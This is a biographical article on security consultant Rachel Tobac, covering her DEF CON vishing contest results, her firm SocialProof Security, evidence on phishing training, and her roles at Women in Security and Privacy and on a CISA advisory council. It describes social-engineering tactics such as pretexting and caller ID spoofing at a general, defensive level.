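# Rachel Tobac: From DEF CON Social-Engineering Contests to SocialProof Security

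## From teaching to three second places at DEF CON

Rachel Tobac is an American hacker and the chief executive of SocialProof Security, a company that trains and tests organisations against fraud that relies on persuasion. She uses much the same methods as the fraudsters, but with the client's permission. She phones, emails or messages an employee, pretends to be someone with a good reason to ask, and gets information or access. She told the podcast Darknet Diaries that she has never written a line of code. She first became known at DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, where she came second in a telephone social-engineering contest in 2016, 2017 and 2018.

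Social engineering means persuading or deceiving a person into revealing information, granting access or sending money. Vishing, short for voice phishing, is social engineering by telephone. The caller needs a pretext, which is a false identity and a story that explains the call. Good pretexts usually draw on open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is information anyone can gather from public sources such as social media and job advertisements. Many callers also use caller ID spoofing to make a call appear to come from another number, such as a colleague's.

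Tobac came to social engineering late and from outside the field. She went to Allegheny College in Pennsylvania, where she worked in a rat laboratory and, according to *Homegrown Hacker*, a profile in her home-town Mt. Lebanon Magazine, took a dual major in neuroscience and applied behavioral analysis, the practical study of how consequences shape behaviour. In an interview for Assured's *Getting to Know* (2022), she said that she then taught children with disabilities for six years, in several schools and age groups, ending at a small private school in the San Francisco Bay Area. She says that when a friend suggested Silicon Valley, she had no idea what it was. She joined an education technology start-up after about a hundred job applications.

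The six years of teaching are hard to fit into Tobac's timeline. She left high school in 2007, so a four-year degree would have ended in 2011, and by her own account she was already working in technology when she first saw DEF CON, most likely in 2015. Perhaps she began teaching as a student, but the rest of her story doesn't depend on when she started.

Tobac worked at Course Hero, an online study platform. She says she started in community management and then moved to user research, studying how people use a product and where it frustrates them. According to the home-town profile, she was in user research before the contest. But *The Privacy Advisor Podcast*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), introduced her in spring 2017 as a senior community manager. That introduction came between her first two contests, so it is better evidence of the job she held when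 she first competed.

Her husband, Evan Tobac, who worked in security, found the contest. He rang her from the convention to describe people in a glass booth persuading companies over the phone to give up information, and compared it to the calls she made every month to get the cable bill lowered. She declined, but he rang again and she flew in on the Saturday. After watching a few calls, she decided to apply. The Assured interview places this visit at DEF CON 22, in 2014, and her debut a year later. That cannot be right if she first competed at DEF CON 24, in August 2016. The IAPP notice also has her husband attending the year before she took part. She spent the year before she competed reading books and listening to hacking podcasts, and sent in an application video in the style of the TV series *Twin Peaks*.

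### The contest and its rules

In the Social Engineering Capture the Flag, or SECTF, competitors earn points by obtaining listed pieces of information, called flags, about a target company. Social-Engineer's *The DEF CON 24 Social Engineering Capture the Flag Report* (2016) describes Tobac's first year in detail. Social-Engineer is a commercial firm whose noncommercial arm ran the event. The report is the obvious authority on the contest's rules and numbers, but its broad conclusions about how badly companies do deserve some caution because it recommends more training and testing, and the firm sells training in the field.

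More than 150 people applied in 2016, each with a 90-second video, and the organisers picked 14. They looked for people who wanted to learn and tried to judge each applicant's intentions. Many of the 14 came from outside security, and many had never deliberately made a social-engineering call before. Tobac's lack of experience was fairly ordinary in that year's field, though interviewers tend to treat it as astonishing. The organisers wanted novices because part of the contest's purpose was to show what a novice could get.

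Each contestant drew one company at random. All 14 targets, including Symantec, IBM, Cisco and Deloitte, sold information security or had a business in it. Social-Engineer had asked for volunteers, but no company came forward, so none of the 14 knew they were targets.

For three weeks the contestants did OSINT and wrote it up as a professional report. They could use only public sources and could not visit the company, speak to its staff, or break into its buildings or networks. They still found a good deal. An employee of one target had tweeted the office wireless password, job advertisements revealed which systems companies ran, and one contestant read the name of a waste contractor off a Google Street View image.

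The second half took place in Las Vegas, in a soundproof booth in front of an audience. Tobac has given the audience's size as both 400 and 500. Each contestant had 25 minutes, a list of numbers to call and a list of numbers to spoof, and could make as many calls as time allowed. Three judges scored the calls live. Nevada requires both parties to consent to a recording, so the organisers banned everyone, including the audience, from recording. Accounts of Tobac's calls therefore rest on memory, mostly her own.

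Several rules protected the people who picked up the phone. Contestants could not ask for passwords, credit card details or social security numbers. The organisers kept no record of who was reached, and they excluded government, education, healthcare and finance targets. They also banned what they called negative pretexting, meaning threats of discipline or any story that works through extreme fear or anger. In 2016 one contestant broke this rule, and the judges interrupted his call and had him ring the employee back to put it right. When an employee refused to answer or hung up, the audience applauded.

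Under these limits, contestants in the booth collected facts that an attacker could use to prepare a break-in, and at most persuaded an employee to open a harmless web address. None of them entered a computer system, although Tobac and her interviewers freely use the word "hack" about the contest.

### How the points worked

A flag earned half points in the written report and full points by phone. The 2016 list ran from the trivial to the technical:

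| Flag | Points in the report | Points by phone |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company has a cafeteria | 4 | 8 |
| Which anti-virus system it uses | 5 | 10 |
| Which version of its web browser it runs | 8 | 16 |
| What type of badge opens its doors | 8 | 16 |
| An employee opens a web address that the contestant names | not available | 26 |

A contestant could also win the same flag again from each new person. Three employees opening the address earned the contestant 3 × 26 = 78 points, while finding every flag on the list once through research alone earned 125. The report could earn up to 225 points. The rest apparently went to quality and presentation, and included a 10-point bonus for handing it in early.

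Across the 14 contestants, the judges awarded 1,698 points for reports and 4,352 for calls, so calls earned about 72% of the total. Part of that gap came from the half rate for reports. Doubling every report point to cancel it still leaves calls with 56%, and that overcorrects because some report points rewarded presentation. The contest was mainly about keeping strangers talking, so Tobac, a former teacher with a background in improvised comedy, was at less of a disadvantage than her lack of technical training suggests.

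Luck mattered too. Chris Kirsch, who won in 2017, recalled in The CyberWire's *Capture the Flag, Black Badges and social engineering tricks* (2021) that he had done well in the written part the year before but had no success on stage, because it was a Saturday afternoon and nobody picked up. Social-Engineer counted two contestants in 2016 who won no flags by phone because nobody answered. Which company a contestant drew probably mattered as well. In a recap written just after the event, Social-Engineer called the Friday session the hardest in the contest's seven years, with some contestants shut down completely. A comparison of the two days' company lists with the final ranking shows that the four companies that gave up the most points were all called on the Saturday.

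### Three years, three other winners

Tobac has often told the story of her first turn in the booth. She played a confused new employee, collected flag after flag, and came out thinking she had perhaps done all right. She got a standing ovation. Her role fits what the organisers noticed that year. Newcomers struggled most with believable pretexts, but several used their real nervousness in the act, and younger-sounding contestants did well as interns or students.

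Tobac has described her target only as "a major consulting firm". It may have been Deloitte, which is best known for accounting and consulting. Social-Engineer ranked the companies by the points their assigned contestants took from them, and Deloitte gave up the second-highest total, behind Comcast Xfinity, which would match Tobac's second place. This is an inference, and neither Tobac nor the organisers seem to have confirmed it.

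The organisers announced the 2016 result on the spot for the first time, and in their recap they congratulated "Chris and Rachel" without surnames. Chris was the security consultant Chris Silvers. His profile at the research firm IANS, *Chris Silvers*, lists the DEF CON 24 title and the black badge that came with it, which gives its holder free entry to DEF CON for life. NolaCon's *Chris Silvers*, a speaker biography and so not a neutral source, adds that his winning score broke the record, which would mean that Tobac finished second to a record score.

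In 2017 the targets were toy and gaming companies. DeBlock, a volunteer who managed the queue for the room, remembered calls to video game companies. Kirsch won. By his account, he drew on the three weeks of research in his calls. He had studied the company's internal jargon and what each department cared about, and he chose to ring a shop because he expected its staff to have had less training than a call centre's. The sources for Tobac's second place that year are her own account and biographies such as SXSW's *Rachel Tobac*, written for a conference programme.

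The evidence for 2018 is firmer. Whitney Maxwell won first place and a black badge with calls to a Fortune 500 company, according to SC World's *Whitney Maxwell*. That autumn the organisers ran another SECTF, this time against energy companies, at DerbyCon, a convention in Louisville. A photo caption in Social-Engineer's *The SEVillage at DerbyCon* (2018) identifies Tobac as DEF CON's second-place winner. The same recap says women had won all of that year's SECTF prizes, which is consistent with Maxwell placing first and Tobac second. The two contests together covered 20 Fortune 500 companies, according to Social-Engineer's *2018 Social Engineering Capture The Flag Report* (2018).

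Maxwell and Tobac then appeared together on the organisers' programme, The Social-Engineer Podcast (2018), billed as two women "who were never in the industry". That was true of Tobac in 2016, but by October 2018 she had been running a security company for about a year, after people who saw her compete began inviting her to speak at their firms. Maxwell had finished a master's degree with an emphasis on cyber security in December 2017.

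The contest also led Tobac to the nonprofit Women in Security and Privacy, and she returned as a judge in 2022. By then the contest had new hosts, led by a hacker who goes by Snow. On a podcast from the privacy company DeleteMe, Snow described the current format, in which teams rather than individuals research a real company for weeks with help from coaches, then have 22 minutes to make live calls.

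### How Tobac explains her results

Tobac traces her telephone manner to training a rat as a student. She said in New America's *A Human to Know* (2017) that she taught it to press a lever when it heard the rapper T-Pain but not when it heard Ludacris. Trainers usually do this by rewarding a press after one sound and ignoring it after the other, until the animal presses only after the first. On a call, Tobac says, her tone of voice is the reward. She sounds pleased when the other person offers something she needs. When they tell her something she already knows or cannot use, she withholds the encouragement, a technique that behaviourists call extinction. The conversation is then supposed to drift towards whatever she encouraged.

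She calls the two procedures exactly the same, which seems too strong. A laboratory rat gets many trials on a single response, while a phone call lasts a few minutes and the employee who answers already has a lifelong habit of being polite to callers. Reinforcement might well steer a conversation already under way, but it does not explain why the employee starts talking to a stranger.

Tobac uses reciprocation, one of psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion. People tend to return what they receive, so a caller who first volunteers something personal is more likely to hear something personal back. She sees improvised comedy, which she performed at weekends before she worked in technology, as useful here because it depends on the same give and take. She also says that a person who laughs and commiserates with you is less threatening. Improvisers get used to performing in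 public without a script, which may have helped her in the contest's glass booth.

Tobac also said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Q&A* that she states something she knows to be wrong and lets the other person correct her. The organisers saw successful contestants do the same in 2016. They also noted that the best callers built rapport, began with harmless questions, and changed their story quickly when a call went badly. So people who watched the whole field support parts of Tobac's explanation, but the judges' published observations contain nothing like her reinforcement theory.

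They put preparation first. The strongest contestants arrived with more phone numbers than they needed and already knew the company's internal terms. Tobac also spent hundreds of hours preparing, according to the Mt. Lebanon profile, and that work probably deserves more credit than the rat.

The rules also helped Tobac. They barred fear and threats, so contestants had to rely on charm, helplessness or plausible routine, which suits her style. Fraudsters have no judge to interrupt them, and her results cannot show how employees would respond to a caller who frightens them.

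### "Winner"

Several outlets have wrongly reported that Tobac won the contest. The IAPP's podcast page from spring 2017 described her as the winner of the 2016 contest, and a later IAPP notice, *Her job was to infiltrate*, described her as returning to defend the title. Infosecurity Magazine credited her with three wins. A host on The CyberWire said she had won multiple times, just after the programme played its interview with Kirsch, who won in 2017.

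In the Infosecurity interview, Tobac calls herself "a winner of that competition three years in a row", but she told Assured that she came second "every single time" and found it funny.

The confusion probably began with the organisers, whose 2016 recap announced "the winners", congratulated Silvers and Tobac together, and referred to a "2nd place winner". They used "winner" for anyone who took a prize, and freeCodeCamp used it in the same sense when it called her "one of the winners" three times. Without "2nd place", though, most readers will take "winner" to mean first place. Silvers came first in 2016, Kirsch in 2017 and Maxwell in 2018, so there is no year in which Tobac could have done so.

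Social-Engineer promises not to reveal contestants' personal information, and its 2016 report does not list scores by name, so readers cannot find Tobac's total there or the margin by which Silvers beat her.

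## SocialProof Security and its work for companies

Tobac and her husband, Evan, founded SocialProof Security in 2017, after people who had watched her at DEF CON asked her to tell the story at their companies. In DevOps Institute's *Cybersecurity with a Song featuring Rachel Tobac*, a podcast interview recorded before August 2023, she says these requests came after she had placed second three times. Some must have come earlier, because she told Long in *Hacker Q&A with Rachel Tobac* that the couple started the company after her second contest, and she was already describing its services to New America in October 2017.

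Rachel Tobac is the company's public face, making the calls, giving the talks and singing in the videos. Evan Tobac handles the technical side, including hardware hacking and exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of software flaws). SocialProof Security's *NEW*, an older copy of the company's home page, describes this division of work. It still mentions COVID-19, so its list of eight services may be out of date, and it gives no staff numbers. ZoomInfo's *Socialproof Security* lists one to ten employees, but ZoomInfo is a data broker, and brokers often estimate such figures.

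Many of the company's legal, financial, medical and technology clients prefer to remain private. Tobac also told Roth, in *Interview With a Hacker*, that she and Evan help individuals such as politicians and celebrities. Because so many clients are unnamed, most of what outsiders know about particular jobs comes from Tobac.

### From talks to test attacks

Talks came first. In the live version, Tobac takes a target, develops a pretext and prepares an attack while the audience watches.

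By October 2017 the company was also reviewing what a client's staff revealed online. The Tobacs gathered everything they could find on social media and wrote the phone scripts they would use against the employees. Much of the material looks harmless, such as a photo of someone posing with balloons for a work anniversary. But a laptop in the background can show which operating system, browser and mail program the company uses, which helps an attacker choose malware that suits the machine. Tobac says that if there is a picture of a dog on the desk, she will play a recording of barking during the call to build rapport.

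She had used the same kind of research in the 2017 contest. She found an employee's travel plans on Twitter, posed as them, and asked an agent in the company's network operations centre to check that her presentation would work. Within a couple of minutes, the agent opened the web address she gave, and became suspicious only when she asked about work schedules.

Another early service adapted the contest for employee training. Teams race to find flags about a target company in public sources, and the winners get a prize. Tobac told Long that she could train employees in an hour and then have them research a target, and that some realised during the exercise that they had leaked information on their own Instagram accounts.

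In the company's workshops on identity checks, a client's staff review how they verify callers and then update the procedure. Help desks and account managers often get requests to change the email address on an account. Whoever controls that address can usually reset the password, so an agent who agrees to the wrong request may give away the whole account.

In its penetration tests, SocialProof attacks the client by phone, email, chat, text message or social media, then delivers a report with recommendations. On one early assignment, Tobac called hotels to find out what software they used. She pretended to be a colleague at a sister hotel whose computer wasn't working. She knew from Twitter that the woman she was calling was friends with the supposed colleague's supervisor, and this connection made the woman more willing to help. Tobac then got the details by making deliberate mistakes, as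 she usually does.

### The bank test

Tobac's clearest example of a penetration test is a job for a bank that wanted to know whether she could steal from its customers. They set up three test accounts so that no customer's money was at risk, and did not tell the customer support teams which accounts these were, so the agents had no reason to treat the calls differently. Tobac's team tried to take over the accounts and got money out of two of them.

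She does not name the bank or explain how the successful attempts worked. Three attempts are far too few to estimate how often such an attack succeeds. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, two successes in three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. But even one theft would have shown the bank that a stranger could get through its checks.

After a test like this, the company works with the client to change the checks and explains to staff why. Tobac does not mention attacking the bank's accounts again, which would have been the obvious way to test the changes.

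### Why personal facts are weak proof

Tobac considers knowledge-based authentication one of the biggest weaknesses she finds. An agent asks for facts such as a current address, a date of birth, a childhood street or the last four digits of a credit card, and accepts correct answers as proof of identity. But relatives know many of these facts, people post them online, and criminals can get them from data breaches. Customers also can't change a stolen date of birth the way they can a password. If the check relies on a phone number, caller ID spoofing may be enough. Tobac took over a CNN reporter's accounts by calling companies that used checks like these.

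A caller can also use one successful request to prepare for the next. In an example Tobac gave DevOps Institute, the caller claims to have lost her phone and gets the company to change the number on the account. She hangs up, calls back and asks to change the email address. She can now pass a phone-based check because the number on file is hers.

Tobac recommends confirming a caller's identity through a second channel. The agent texts a code to the customer's phone and asks the caller to read it out. Spoofing the customer's number does not help an attacker, because the text still goes to the real customer. To intercept it, the attacker would need a SIM swap, which means getting the phone company to move the customer's number to another SIM card. The method also fails if the company has already let the attacker change the number on file, or if the customer gives the code to an attacker who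 calls posing as the company.

Employees can also use a second channel to check a message. If a colleague's email looks odd, Tobac advises calling them on the number you already have.

Multi-factor authentication applies the same idea to logging in, and the right form depends on who is likely to attack. Tobac told Roth that codes sent by text message are better than nothing in many cases, but that better-known people should switch to an authenticator app or a hardware security key. A fraudster can still trick an app user into reading out the code or typing it into a fake site. A security key prevents both because it produces no code and works only with the web address where the user registered it.

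Tobac's usual example is the 2020 Twitter hack, in which an attacker posing as IT support got an employee's password and then posted from the accounts of Barack Obama and Elon Musk, among others. She describes the hack inconsistently, saying first that the employee's account had no multi-factor authentication and moments later that Twitter used the app-based kind. Only the second version supports her argument for security keys, which she says Twitter adopted afterwards.

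### Who is responsible

On the podcast, host Eveline Oehrlich recalled a call in which a service agent read out an address for Tobac to confirm. Oehrlich said the front-line employee needed to think it through. Tobac disagreed. She said an agent's job is to help people get into their accounts, and nobody can expect an agent to invent a way to verify callers on the spot. "We can't blame people," she said, adding that companies have to update their protocols. She had taken the same position in 2017, when she told New America that the click rate on phishing emails would never reach zero and that this was not the user's fault.

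One of Tobac's own habits supports this view. If an employee keeps asking who she is, she hangs up and tries someone else. She offered this as a reason to train employees, but it seems to me a better argument for fixing the procedure, because one alert employee may only send the attacker to a less alert colleague, while a good procedure covers everyone who answers the phone.

Procedures still depend on people, though. A sympathetic caller can talk an agent into making an exception. A customer who really has lost her phone will fail the same check that stops a fraudster, so someone has to decide how she gets back into her account. Staff are more likely to follow an awkward rule if they know its purpose, so training still has a place even on Tobac's view.

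### A sea shanty about passwords

Clients who had booked live sessions began asking for videos because new employees were always starting. In 2021, when sea shanties were popular on TikTok, Tobac, who has a background in musical theatre, posted one about password managers and multi-factor authentication. By her count, the video quickly passed 400,000 views and more than 100 companies got in touch. They wanted more songs, and some told her that employees were suddenly asking how to get a password manager. She also sang a security shanty on *No Password Required*, a podcast presented by the law firm Carlton Fields.

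The company then tried out songs and spoken videos on subjects such as phishing, ransomware and software updates. Tobac says that about 80% of people loved the music and about 20% felt they learned better from speech, so the company made both. She also says that more than 160 companies asked for a demonstration in the first three weeks. Clients can add quizzes to the modules. The videos last two to three minutes according to the company's home page, and three to five minutes according to Phin Security, which offers them to firms that manage other companies' IT.

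All the audience figures come from Tobac, who does not say how many people the 80/20 split is based on. The figures suggest that people like the videos, but do not measure whether viewers then fall for fewer attacks. The reports of employees asking about password managers come closest to evidence of a change in behaviour.

### Does awareness training work?

The best independent evidence comes from a large trial of other companies' products. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a medical centre. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups, then sent its staff simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds in 2023, using ten different messages in all. Employees in four of the groups saw a training page whenever they clicked on the link, while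 the control group saw only an error message.

The training was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either generic or adapted to the email that had just fooled the employee. The click rates below are simple averages of the published rates for the ten emails.

| Group | Average click rate | Training sessions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.8% | none offered |
| Generic static | 12.2% | 32.6% |
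| Generic interactive | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Adapted static | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| Adapted interactive | 12.1% | 23.5% |

Training lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, a statistically significant effect, but the choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, which fits Tobac's view that the rate will never reach zero.

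The organisation also required an annual course, with videos and quizzes from the training company KnowBe4. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year. Because the course was compulsory, this part of the study had no untrained control group and is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

The effect was probably small partly because few people paid attention. More than half of the sessions on the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but did not finish it. The exercise may have taught them something, or people who finish such exercises may be more careful to begin with.

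Other trials have had mixed results. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees, voluntary training after a click did not help and may have made people more susceptible. Lain and Jost found in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) that training worked mainly as a periodic reminder of the threat, because employees rarely read the content. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a more encouraging 2017 experiment with 355 university students and staff. Ten days after training, those who had learned mindfulness techniques were less susceptible to a phishing email than those who had learned rules or received no training.

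Proofpoint, whose platform and training pages UC San Diego Health used, responded that the results were predictable from learning science. It sells phishing training, so it has an interest in showing that a better programme would work.

These results matter most for SocialProof's videos, which clients use for onboarding and monthly training, much as UC San Diego Health used its annual course. None of these trials tested songs. A catchy chorus might be the kind of reminder Lain and Jost found useful, but in their study, emails that only warned of consequences worked as well as training, and such emails cost almost nothing.

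The results are less applicable to Tobac's live sessions because Ho and colleagues did not test live teaching. They accept that tailored instruction might do much better, if an organisation could afford it for everyone. They studied a single healthcare organisation, and they counted only clicks, so they do not know how many employees would have gone on to enter a password. They also did not measure how quickly staff reported suspicious emails. Tobac encourages quick reporting because it lets the company warn everyone else.

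The study does not directly address phone fraud, penetration tests or the workshops on identity checks. But its authors suggest that organisations may get more for their money from technical defences, especially hardware-based multi-factor authentication and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. Tobac recommends both tools. The workshops lack a comparable trial, but a client could test the new checks fairly cheaply by having someone try to steal from more test accounts.

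## Women in Security and Privacy and advice to the US government

Besides running SocialProof Security, Tobac has chaired the board of Women in Security and Privacy (WISP), a nonprofit that helps women build careers in the two fields. WISP recruited her at the 2016 contest. She later sat on a council of outside experts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

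### From the awards podium to the board

Women in Security and Privacy (WISP) is based in San Francisco. *From 7 to 700* (Ahmad, 2016) reports that seven founders first met in 2014 and that the group had more than 700 members across the country by June 2016. Kenesa Ahmad was a founder and WISP's project director. The Org's *Women in Security and Privacy*, an organisation chart and not a strong source, also lists Elena Elkina, Alya Franklin, K. Anna Vaccari and Jasmine Vyas as co-founders.

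In 2016 WISP became a fiscally sponsored project of Community Initiatives, a Bay Area charity. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity accepts donations for a smaller group, so the group doesn't have to set up its own charity. The sponsor normally reports the money in its own tax return, so WISP's published figures are probably the easiest guide to what its programmes cost.

Women in Security and Privacy (WISP) was at DEF CON in August 2016, when Tobac first competed. WISP's *Cybersecurity and Hacking Fun in Las Vegas* describes a Friday-night quiz called Hacker Jeopardy, at which some women stripped to their underwear while a panel of men drank beer and answered questions full of innuendo. After complaints on social media, the organisers replaced the stripping in Saturday's final with $100 donations to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. WISP also spoke to DEF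 CON's organisers about attracting more women attendees and speakers.

Tobac told the research firm Forrester (2022) that "Elena from the WISP board", presumably Elkina, was waiting for her when she stepped off the podium after taking second place. Elena asked her to get involved as creative director. Tobac served on the board in that role, working on WISP's social media and branding, before being nominated for chair. In spring 2017, IAPP described her as actively working within WISP but did not give a title.

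Tobac was chair of Women in Security and Privacy by 7 September 2018, when IAPP used the title in a podcast notice. An undated speaker biography from the Cyber Security Summit also calls her chair. It mentions the 2016 and 2017 contests but not the one in August 2018, so it probably predates that contest. If so, she went from newcomer to chair in under two years.

Tobac says the chair sets WISP's strategy and cultural tone, finds out what members need most, and helps prioritise projects. She also looks for organisations willing to give money or free places. WISP relies on volunteers, and according to the Cyber Security Summit biography, Tobac does the job in her spare time.

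### Fifty-seven places at DEF CON

In summer 2018 WISP set out to send two women to DEF CON. It asked for donations on Twitter and reported that seven days later it had enough to send 57 (WISP, 2018). It had only about 6,050 Twitter followers at the end of that year, so the appeal probably spread well beyond them.

Each scholarship cost a donor $780, according to WISP (2019). Of that, $500 was a stipend for travel and accommodation, and the other $280 went towards the entry badge and a programme of events and support for the group. At that price, 57 scholarships come to $44,460, which WISP raised from hundreds of individuals and companies.

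It seems fair to credit Tobac with starting the drive to send women to DEF CON, and WISP and its donors with the 57 places. IAPP's *How 57 women won a trip to DEFCON* (2018) credits her with the idea, saying she noticed how few women attended and decided to bring others with her. WISP's announcement uses "we" throughout and names no organiser, which is compatible with IAPP's account. Tobac has also called arranging scholarships the best part of her job. However, IAPP was promoting an interview with her, and the same notice wrongly describes her as "winning" the contest for three years.

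The recipients were not all beginners. One, whose interests included container and cloud security, planned to start a team for women who were newer to hacking contests. Another hoped to watch the social-engineering contest in which Tobac was about to compete.

DEF CON accounted for most of the scholarships that WISP (2018) listed in its annual report:

| Conference or course | Women sponsored | What WISP provided |
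|---|---|---|
| DEF CON | 57 | Ticket and travel |
| FireEye/Mandiant reverse-engineering course | 10 | Ticket |
| DerbyCon | 8 | Ticket |
| Black Hat | 6 | Ticket |

That makes 81 places, about 70% of them at DEF CON. WISP also held 13 events that year and made more than 100 matches in Tandem, a mentoring scheme in which each partner is both mentor and mentee. It opened affiliate groups in New York and Dublin.

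For 2019, WISP raised the amount of a DEF CON scholarship to $900 because it expected tickets to be more expensive, and it invited women and non-binary people to apply. It also sent eight people to the RSA Conference, a large security industry event (WISP, 2019). In 2022, Forrester paid for four women new to security to attend its conference, where they met analysts and heads of security.

Forrester asked Tobac what outcomes or metrics WISP had to show for such partnerships. She answered that WISP supports hundreds of people in their careers every year, and pointed to success stories and its blog. Donors can learn from her answer how many people WISP reaches, but not whether a week in Las Vegas leads to a job. People who apply for scholarships may be unusually determined and would have found jobs without one. WISP could get a better idea by following both the applicants it accepts and those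 it turns down.

WISP has continued the scholarships, and its *Hacker Summer Camp 2025* (2025) offered places at four Las Vegas conferences, including DEF CON. According to WISP's *DEF CON Scholars*, one recipient was preparing for her first vishing competition there, and another looked forward to hearing from "leaders like Rachel Tobac".

WISP was still active in August 2026, and by then its stated mission covered "women and underrepresented communities". It is less clear whether Tobac still chairs the board. The Forrester interview is the latest dated confirmation, and the scholar who mentioned her in 2025 did not say what position she held. One conference biography describes her as chair in the present tense, but conferences often reuse old biographies. WISP's team page, *Advancing women and underrepresented communities to lead the future*, has photographs of board members but no names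 in its text.

### A seat on CISA's Technical Advisory Council

In November 2021 Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said she wanted to recruit hackers as advisers, according to Roll Call's *Top US cyber official to enlist white-hat hackers as advisers* (2021). White-hat hackers look for security flaws so that someone can fix them. Easterly had worked as a hacker for the National Security Agency.

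They joined through the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, which the Department of Homeland Security had established in June 2021 under an act of Congress. The committee first met on 10 December 2021, shortly after CISA named its first 23 members. CISA (2021) announced five subcommittees, including Igniting the Hacker Community, which was to create a Technical Advisory Council of hackers, vulnerability researchers and threat-intelligence experts.

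By March 2022 the subcommittee had taken the name Technical Advisory Council. According to CISA's minutes (2022), its chair, DEF CON founder Jeff Moss, said that the technical community tended to trust people and distrust organisations, so CISA would have to build trust with researchers person to person.

CISA's *Subcommittee Factsheet*, dated 19 May 2022, lists Tobac as a member, so she joined between December 2021 and that date. Moss's role may help explain the invitation, since she had competed at his convention three times, but that is a guess.

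Tobac belonged to the council but not to its parent committee. The factsheet lists her as one of the council's "subcommittee members", separately from the "CSAC members" who sat on the full committee. She could help draft recommendations, but the full committee voted on whether to send them to the director, who was free to ignore them because the committee was only advisory.

The council had eleven members in June 2022. Besides Moss and Tobac, they were:

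- Dino Dai Zovi and Runa Sandvik, security researchers
- Luiz Eduardo of Aruba Threat Labs
- Isiah Jones of National Resilience
- Kurt Opsahl of the Electronic Frontier Foundation
- Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University
- David Weston of Microsoft
- Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House
- Yan Zhu of Brave Software

Tobac seems to have been the only one who specialised in social engineering. She stayed on the list as others joined and left, and appears in both CISA's *CSAC Subcommittee Fact Sheet* (2023), from September, and CISA's *CSAC Subcommittee Fact Sheet* (2024), from May.

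### What the council recommended

The council's first recommendations, in June 2022, dealt with software flaws and information about attackers. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Vulnerability Discovery and Disclosure Recommendations* (2022) begins with the problem facing a researcher who finds a flaw in a product such as a medical device. The manufacturer may be hostile, hard to reach or out of business. If the researcher keeps quiet, people unknowingly go on using an unsafe product, but publishing the flaw also reveals it to attackers.

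Many of the people who report flaws work alone and have little time for paperwork. The council therefore wanted CISA to make reporting easier and more rewarding. It proposed a central platform where researchers could submit flaws and track their reports. It also proposed cash awards, public recognition and work with Congress to reduce the legal risk of reporting in good faith. Finally, it wanted CISA to require civilian federal agencies to use security.txt, a standard file on a website that explains how to report a flaw.

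The council also wanted manufacturers to hand over a copy of every version they released of their firmware, the software built into a device, so that researchers could eventually search the archive for flaws automatically.

The second set of recommendations covered threat intelligence, information that helps defenders recognise and stop attacks. CISA already shared lists of warning signs, such as internet addresses that attackers had used. But attackers can change addresses quickly, and a small local government may have nobody who knows how to use the lists. The council suggested a shared online service where defenders could look up and comment on threats. It also suggested a free package of preconfigured security software so that small organisations could act on warnings.

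Moss presented the June proposals, and the full committee approved them, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Annual Report* (2022). The approval did not require CISA to carry them out.

In September 2023 the council reported on high-risk communities. CISA's *CSAC September Quarterly Meeting Summary* (2023) defines these as groups that have been targeted by skilled, persistent attackers, have little capacity to defend themselves and get little cybersecurity help from the government. Of the council's subjects, this is probably the closest to Tobac's work, because such attackers often begin by sending one person a deceptive message.

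CISA's *CSAC Factsheet* (2024) lists open source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse, as part of the committee's work for 2024. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the committee approved four reports from its subcommittees, including one on open source security. The other three cover topics assigned to other subcommittees, so the open source report most likely came from the council.

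Tobac's contribution to this work is unclear, because the June 2022 report lists her among the members but does not identify who proposed or wrote what. Her background in user research would have been useful in working out why people give up on reporting a flaw, though this is speculation. Neither set of June recommendations covers phone fraud or the identity checks she usually criticises. The proposal closest to her public advice came from a different subcommittee, which wanted companies working with the federal government to fully adopt multi-factor authentication by 2025 (CISA, 2022).

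### The end of the council's membership

On 20 January 2025, the first day of the second Trump administration, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees. Nine days later Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), wrote to the new secretary, Kristi Noem, to object. He accepted that every president may choose advisers, but argued that dismissing them all before replacements were ready would interrupt national security work and delay activities required by law. He asked Noem to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified successors.

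Peters listed CISA's committee among those that Congress had created, so the department could remove its members, but presumably only Congress could have abolished it. His letter does not mention subcommittees, so it is unclear whether the order formally covered people like Tobac, who had a seat on the council but not on the parent committee. Whether it did makes little practical difference, because Moss lost his place on the parent committee and the council no longer had a sitting committee to vote on its reports.

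The committee charter that CISA (2023) filed with Congress in May 2023 was due to lapse after two years unless the department renewed it. In August 2025 the committee's web page still showed the 2023 charter and listed no members. The page may just have been out of date, but there is no sign that CISA had appointed a new committee by 2026.

Tobac's seat therefore almost certainly ended in January 2025, if she had not already left. Her social-media profile dates the role to Easterly's time as director, which is consistent with this. The conference biography that still lists the role as current is out of date.

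## Public demonstrations and commentary on fraud

In 2017 and 2018, Tobac spoke mostly on podcasts for people who worked in privacy or security. She reached a much larger audience in October 2019, when CNN ran a story in which she hacked one of its reporters. Nine months later, attackers gained access to Twitter by deceiving employees over the phone, and journalists called Tobac to ask how. In 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* hired her to trick one of its staff with a cloned voice.

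### Hacking a CNN reporter

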